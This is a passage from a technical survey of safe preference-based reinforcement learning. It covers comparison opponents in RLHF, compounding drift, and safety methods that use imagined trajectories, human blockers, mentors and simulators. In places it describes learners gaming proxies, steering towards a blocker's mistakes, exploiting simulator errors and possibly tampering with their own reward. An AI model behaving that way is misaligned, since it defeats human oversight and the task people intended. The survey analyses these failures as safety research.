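The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's guarantee explains this. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy depends on the square of this factor, $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Xie and colleagues leave it out of their short summary of the result, where they state that the number of comparisons grows with coverability and the inverse square of the error.

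| Maximum reward | Best answer beats the worst | Lower bound lasts at most | Exponential factor in XPO's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 rounds | 3,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74 rounds | 490 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 11,000 rounds | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ |

With a maximum reward of 10, XPO's guarantee becomes meaningful in practice only after far more comparisons than the lower bound covers. The two results are consistent, but the number of comparisons XPO needs could fall anywhere in a huge range. With a maximum reward of 2, the lower bound stops applying almost immediately, so it isn't a reason to avoid a fixed opponent.

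Xie and colleagues call the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and note that every earlier guarantee of this kind has it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind ZO-LBPG) argue that it comes from the choice of opponent, because a reward difference is hard to estimate from one-sided answers, as described earlier. Suppose the true difference is 10, which corresponds to a win rate of 99.995%. If we measure 99.9% instead, the formula gives a difference of 6.9. An error of the same size at a win rate of 88% changes the estimate by only about 0.01.

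According to Chen and colleagues, large rewards are common in practice because one response is often clearly better than another, for example when a question has only one correct answer. They expect comparisons with a fixed, weak opponent to work badly in such cases, since people will prefer the learner's response even when it is far from the best.

### Letting the opponent improve

Li and Yan's solution is to compare the learner's two latest policies. Each round of their algorithm works as follows:

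1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and ask which is better.
2. Fit a reward to all the answers so far, with a bonus for rewards under which some policy could do much better than the current one.
3. Make the next policy the best one for that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

The bonus leads the next policy towards responses that might be much better than the current policy's. In the following round, people compare responses from these two policies, which directly tests whether the new policy's are better. In the example with rewards of 0, 10 and 8, both policies soon give mostly good responses, and about half of the pairs compare a response with reward 10 to one with reward 8.

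The guarantee applies to a simplified problem with no prompts and a fixed list of $A$ answers. It requires that whenever people strongly prefer one answer to another, the reference gives the better one at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the worse one. Total regret after $T$ comparisons is then at most of the order

$$\kappa^\beta \, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in $A$, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. No part of it grows exponentially with the maximum reward. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only about 2, whereas Li and Yan say their lower bound implies regret at least proportional to $\kappa$ for a fixed opponent.

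The method avoids the exponential factor but learns more slowly in the long run. With a hundred times as many comparisons, regret grows about 11-fold at $\beta = 0.1$ and 22-fold at $\beta = 1$, compared with tenfold under a $\sqrt{T}$ bound. Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids the exponential factor must learn more slowly in this way.

The polynomial includes the square of the number of answers, so the bound is useless for predicting results with language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses. XPO's guarantee is more suitable in this respect because it can exploit similarities between policies. Li and Yan list the extension to prompts as future work.

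Chen and colleagues update the opponent less often. Their method, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. During each interval, one fixed policy generates the opposing responses while the learner improves against it. The improved learner then becomes the opponent for the next interval.

SE-POPO also differs from XPO in its bonus, which favours models that predict a high win rate against the current opponent rather than models that imply a high reward. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so the bonus barely increases when the learner raises its reward estimate for an answer that already wins nearly every time.

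The proof depends on the opponent's response being close in reward to the learner's. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner's response earns at most 1 more reward than the opponent's, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most $20 R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, with both measured against the best response. This factor grows in proportion to the maximum reward instead of exponentially.

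For example, suppose the maximum reward is 10 and both the learner and the opponent give an answer worth 8. The best answer would beat the opponent's 88% of the time and the learner's would win half the time, a difference of 38 percentage points. If the opponent gave an answer worth 0 instead, the difference would be only 0.03 points. An opponent that starts at 0 could improve along with the learner, so that it never falls far behind.

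Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO outperformed methods with and without exploration bonuses on all the benchmarks they used. Because SE-POPO changes both the bonus and the opponent, a better score than XPO's wouldn't by itself show which change helped.

### What is lost when the opponent moves

Once the opponent changes, people no longer compare the learner with the policy they originally trusted. Both methods keep the original model as the anchor, so training still penalizes large departures from it. But an anchor has the drawbacks described earlier, and it can't replace people's judgement of how the learner compares with the original.

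Small losses can then add up unnoticed. Suppose errors in training make each new policy worse than the last by 0.05. People would prefer the older policy only 51% of the time, and it would take thousands of comparisons to distinguish this from a tie. After 60 steps, the total loss is 3, and people would prefer the original model's response to the learner's 95% of the time. But if they were only ever asked to compare each policy with the one before it, they would never see those two responses side by side.

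Comparing the latest policy directly with the original estimates the total change more precisely than adding up the comparisons between neighbouring policies, because the errors in those comparisons accumulate. With 100 answers at each of the 60 steps, the standard error is about 0.2 for each estimated difference and about 1.5 for the total. The direct comparison has a standard error of about 0.5 with only 100 answers in all. A fixed opponent is therefore very good for checking that the learner is still better than the model it replaced, though poor for choosing between two good responses.

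If new responses are compared with those of a model that changes during training, instead of the original, unvetted models also write both responses in every pair rather than one. If the original never writes a harmful response and the other models all do so at the same rate, this doubles the expected number of harmful responses. The increase matters most when real users see the responses or when the models can act as agents.

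Xie and colleagues say XPO's guarantee holds for any fixed opponent and for some that change, such as one that picks an earlier policy at random each time. The original model is among those earlier policies, but by round 100 it would write only about 1% of the opposing responses. The guarantee also still contains the exponential factor.

Another option is to reserve a fixed share of the comparisons for the original model. The next table shows this option in the three-answer example with $\kappa = 1{,}000$, once the learner gives the two good answers equally often.

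| Opponent | Share of pairs comparing 10 with 8 | Average wait for such a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1,000 rounds |
| Previous policy | 50% | 2 rounds |
| Each half the time | 25% | 4 rounds |

Using the original model in half of the comparisons makes useful pairs half as frequent, and using it in all of them makes useful pairs 500 times rarer. Using it in a tenth makes them only 10% rarer, and a run of 60,000 comparisons still includes 6,000 direct checks against this trusted model.

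## When no safe reference policy exists

The methods so far start from a policy that people already trust. Sometimes no such policy exists, and the designer's options then depend on what is missing.

Sometimes there is no safe reference policy because nobody can do the task, so there is no skilled behaviour to copy, although people may still recognize a good result or a dangerous one. In other cases a policy is safe only in familiar situations, like a driver trained on dry roads, and the designer can't tell which situations it can handle. It may also be impossible to check whether a policy is safe, because a dangerous one would cause harm during the test. Or the only safe policy may do nothing useful, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

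### Why safety can't come from nothing

Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons. One puts it permanently in a state that earns 1 per step, and the other puts it permanently in a state that earns nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

If nothing distinguishes the buttons, the learner can only guess. If it presses the left button with probability $p$, its risk of disaster is $p$ in the world where the left button is bad and $1-p$ in the world where the right button is bad. These risks add up to 1, so the risk is 50% or more in at least one world. Over 1,000 steps, pressing the wrong button reduces the total reward by 999. A better algorithm doesn't help, because there are no data before the first press. Human feedback during the run doesn't help either, because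 a person can say that the learner chose badly only after it has chosen.

Now suppose the designer knows that the left button is harmless and earns nothing. The learner can avoid harm forever by pressing it, but it will learn nothing about the right button, because the left button does the same thing whether the right one is highly rewarding or fatal. To learn about the right button, the learner needs either an assumption that connects that button to what it has already seen, such as the smoothness that ZO-LBPG relies on, or information it can get without pressing it.

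### When doing nothing is the safe option

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that sees a situation in each round and either abstains, which is safe, or runs a policy that works in familiar situations. Abstaining always earns 0, while running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward in one fully familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

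Caution alone can't solve this problem if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, and each of 1,000 rounds presents a situation 1,000 units away from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 minus the distance, which is −999 here. It earns 1 in the familiar situation either way, so the learner can't use that situation to tell which is true. Never running the policy gives up a total of 1,000 in the first case, and running it even once loses 999 in the second. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

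They also prove that a learner needs to be cautious. If situations vary so widely that their average distance is infinite, running the policy in the first round without considering the situation can make the expected regret infinite. Many standard algorithms start this way, by trying every action once.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm runs the policy only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where the results so far don't show that it does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. However, the trusted distance increases with the planned number of rounds, so a longer deployment allows a larger single mistake. This is reasonable when later gains can make up for a loss, but not when the loss is a patient's life. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so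 they consider it most meaningful when there are few features.

### A random policy as the reference

A reference policy that only has to provide a useful contrast can meet a much lower standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by replacing PBRR's reference with a randomly initialized policy, and performance was largely unchanged.

The garden example shows how such a poor policy can help. The learner described earlier waters two plants and then spends 90 steps in the bucket. If a random walk happens to water two plants and misses the bucket, the true returns are equal, so about half of people prefer the random walk. The proxy scores the learner's run 92 and the random walk 2, so it predicts that almost nobody will prefer the random walk. About half of the answers therefore contradict the proxy, which is strong evidence against rewarding time in the bucket. Even if the random walk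 waters only one plant, 27% of people prefer it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They argue that a reference policy's usefulness to the proxy depends on how well it covers states and actions missed by the policy the proxy scores highest, not on how well it performs.

In another test, they kept the usual reference but replaced the proxy with a randomly initialized neural network, which had no information about the task. PBRR then no longer reached near-optimal performance in the garden, the only environment where they tried this. They conclude that a designer without an informative proxy would probably do better to learn the reward from scratch. PBRR can therefore work without a skilled reference, but it seems to need a designer who can roughly describe the task. This is encouraging for tasks that nobody can do, because people can often still describe the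 goal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues infer from the test with the random reference that for many tasks "a sufficient reference policy should always be available". This is a fair conclusion about contrast in a simulator, but it doesn't extend to safety. In the insulin task, PBRR runs the reference 39 times in every round, so with real patients a random reference would mean 39 courses of random dosing per round, in addition to the learner's own. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent moving at random in a simulated arena without walls fell off the edge in about half of its episodes.

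A random reference also weakens PBRR's guarantee that the policy it settles on does at least as well as the reference, because a policy can meet that guarantee and still do no better than chance.

In other tasks, a random reference policy may not even provide good contrast. A language model with random weights writes random strings of tokens, and people would prefer almost anything to those, so it would have the drawbacks of a weak fixed opponent right from the first comparison. A random reference suits the four simulators better because the best policy under each one's proxy reward does something so bad that unskilled behaviour can sometimes beat it.

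### Judging behaviour that never happened

People can only give feedback on dangerous behaviour if they see some. Usually this means that the agent has to reach an unsafe state before anyone can tell it not to, as DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) points out. The method it describes, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), avoids this by showing people imaginary runs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, give the full algorithm:

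1. Collect runs from the real environment, and train a model that predicts what each action will do.
2. Use the model to invent trajectories that would be useful to judge.
3. Have a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train a reward model on the labels.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Only then let an agent act, using the model to plan ahead for high predicted reward.

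ReQueST invents four kinds of trajectory. Some are ones on which several reward models disagree, and some are unlike anything labelled so far. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking before it happens. The rest have the lowest predicted reward, so that the person sees plenty of disasters and can confirm that they are disasters. Each trajectory $\tau$ maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

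where $J$ is the score for one of these aims and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a small one lets ReQueST invent situations that the agent might never reach from its usual starting point.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started next to the goal, far from the trap, and in the final test it started in the trap's corner. ReQueST learned to recognize all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which used labels only on runs from the training environment, did not learn to recognize any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

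Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that real runs would seldom reach the trap, and they used a program to supply the labels. ReQueST did best there with $\lambda$ at zero, which let it request labels for any position on the map, whether or not the agent could get there. This shows the value of asking about places the agent hasn't been, but provides little evidence about whether a learned model can depict danger accurately. In a car-racing game, where the states are images, ReQueST also beat the comparison methods, but it did best with the opposite setting, which kept every trajectory consistent with the model.

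The danger may only have moved to an earlier stage. Reddy and colleagues trained their models on random runs, which they acknowledge may visit unsafe states. They argue that a designer takes this risk once and can reuse the model for many tasks. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations instead.

### Safe trajectories from people

Rahtz and colleagues did this with human contractors. Their agent saw a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

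Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, which produced about 15,000 runs for the model. In two further batches, ten hours in all, contractors judged clips generated by the model. The contractors drew a curve showing how good each moment was, with negative values near the edge, instead of labelling steps.

The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them due to contractors' mistakes.

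Rahtz and colleagues then removed all the runs that contained falls, retrained the model and collected new judgements. The new agent was about as safe as the old one, although its model had been trained without any examples of falls. The agent could learn to stay away from the edge because people had given low ratings to the moments just before a fall.

A second arena replaced the cliff with two blocks, and the distance between them determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and barely did the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of imagined clips. It still touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the cliff, since the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

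The experiment by Rahtz and colleagues is much better evidence than the 2019 experiments, because people supplied the data and the images were complex. But the contractors who supplied the trajectories were acting as a safe reference policy. They were told to explore instead of just eating apples, and they didn't have to be good at the task, but they did have to move around safely and visit enough of the arena. ReQueST therefore still needs a reference that is safe and varied, though it needn't be skilled. Rahtz and colleagues note that only a few experts could provide such runs for flying a helicopter, and aerobatics would require demonstrations of the manoeuvres themselves.

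The contractors' judgements also didn't specify the whole task. The curves rewarded getting close to an apple, so an agent could have earned the most reward by standing beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. A rule like this can be wrong in the same ways as any other proxy.

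Some dangers also arise without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it opens its grip, so there are few nearly unsafe moments to rate poorly. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalizes. They also assume that people can recognize unsafe states, but people may not notice if a future system tampers with its own reward.

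### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Someone who can't do a task may still see an accident coming. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learner play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. After four hours, a program that had learned to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking.

Blocking prevented all simple catastrophes without affecting what the learner learned. As an ordinary learner got better at avoiding a catastrophe, it saw fewer examples of it and eventually forgot to avoid it, a failure called *catastrophic forgetting*. Blocking reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but didn't eliminate them, because the learner found situations that the imitator misjudged.

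Even a small error rate in the blocker matters if the learner keeps trying dangerous actions. If the learner attempts 10,000 and the blocker misses one in a thousand, about ten get through. This estimate is probably too low if the learner earns more reward by getting past the blocker, since training will steer it towards the blocker's mistakes.

A person could keep watching instead of handing over to a program, but Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take an infeasible amount of labour in more demanding environments. The person must also react fast enough to block an action. In the OpenAI training run described earlier, someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, which would be quick for starting an investigation but is far too slow for blocking.

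Blocking an action also requires a safe alternative. In a turn-based game, the learner can pick another move. A car on a motorway can't skip its next action, so it needs a fallback such as braking gently, which is itself a small safe reference policy.

### A mentor who answers when asked

Continuous monitoring is unnecessary if the learner can detect when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this in environments without resets, where a mistake may be permanent. The learner starts with no knowledge of the environment and never observes a reward. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state.

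The algorithm works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner looks for a similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds one within a set distance, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, and does what the mentor does.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to improve the ordinary algorithm's proposals.

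The second step assumes that an action the mentor chose in one state is probably also safe in a similar state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer.

An earlier paper on the same idea, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), explains why ordinary guarantees aren't enough here. They imply that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero, but the total chance matters more. Suppose a learner has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of causing a catastrophe at each of $T$ steps. The average risk shrinks as $T$ grows, but over 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the learner has practically no chance of reaching the end without a catastrophe. The paper instead guarantees that the total chance goes to zero.

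Plaut and colleagues extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They prove that both the number of requests and the reward lost compared with the mentor are at most of the order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out logarithms and constants, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a state. Both therefore grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient. They believe this is the first such proof for an unbounded environment with irreversible mistakes.

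The improvement is extremely slow unless $n$ is small. The table shows what the formula gives if the constants are 1.

| Features | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These are upper bounds, so a real learner might need much less help. But the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same rate, so with ten features it is still not very reassuring after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and the bounds are barely useful when $n$ is large. Starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably.

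The learner chooses its distance threshold in advance and uses a smaller one for longer planned runs. Liaw and Plaut's learner, which has no mentor, does the reverse and accepts less familiar situations in longer runs. With a mentor, the learner can become more careful without giving up the reward, because it can ask for help instead of abstaining.

The mentor is a reference policy that is available on request. If the mentor makes fatal mistakes, the guarantee allows the learner to make them nearly as often, and it doesn't require the learner to outperform the mentor. Plaut and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Kosoy that goes further under stronger assumptions, including a finite number of states. In that setting, the learner can eventually approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

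The algorithm also needs to measure exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector, and a learner that mistakes a new danger for something familiar won't ask for help.

An agent needs less foresight if it asks for help after it gets stuck. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots to recognize and avoid states they can't get out of by themselves, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to call a person if they end up in one. Their method needed less practice and fewer interventions than existing ones. It suits a laboratory, where someone can pick the object up, but it can't help when people can't repair the damage either.

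### Simulation

When no safe reference policy exists, designers can train one in a simulator, where failures do no real harm. Wendl and colleagues, whose race car learned safely from a policy trained this way, give two requirements. The designer must know a bound on how far the real result of each action can differ from the simulated one, and the policy must keep its expected cost within the safety limit in every world consistent with that bound.

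Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a policy's cost in the simulator is 15. If simulator errors mean the true cost could be as much as 8 higher, the worst case is 23 and the policy qualifies. If it could be 12 higher, the worst case is 27, and the designer needs a more cautious policy. With a poor enough simulator, the only policy that qualifies may be one that does nothing, or no policy may qualify.

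The designer therefore has to trust a limit on the simulator's errors, and that limit has to come from outside the simulator. The insulin task has a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. A designer could run any number of safety tests in it without hurting anyone, but the tests would only show how the policy treats simulated patients. If real patients respond differently in some situation, more simulated runs won't reveal the difference.

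Training makes this worse because a learner can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as it exploits a proxy's. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment exploited a simulated student this way, whereas a real student would probably have asked what was going on.
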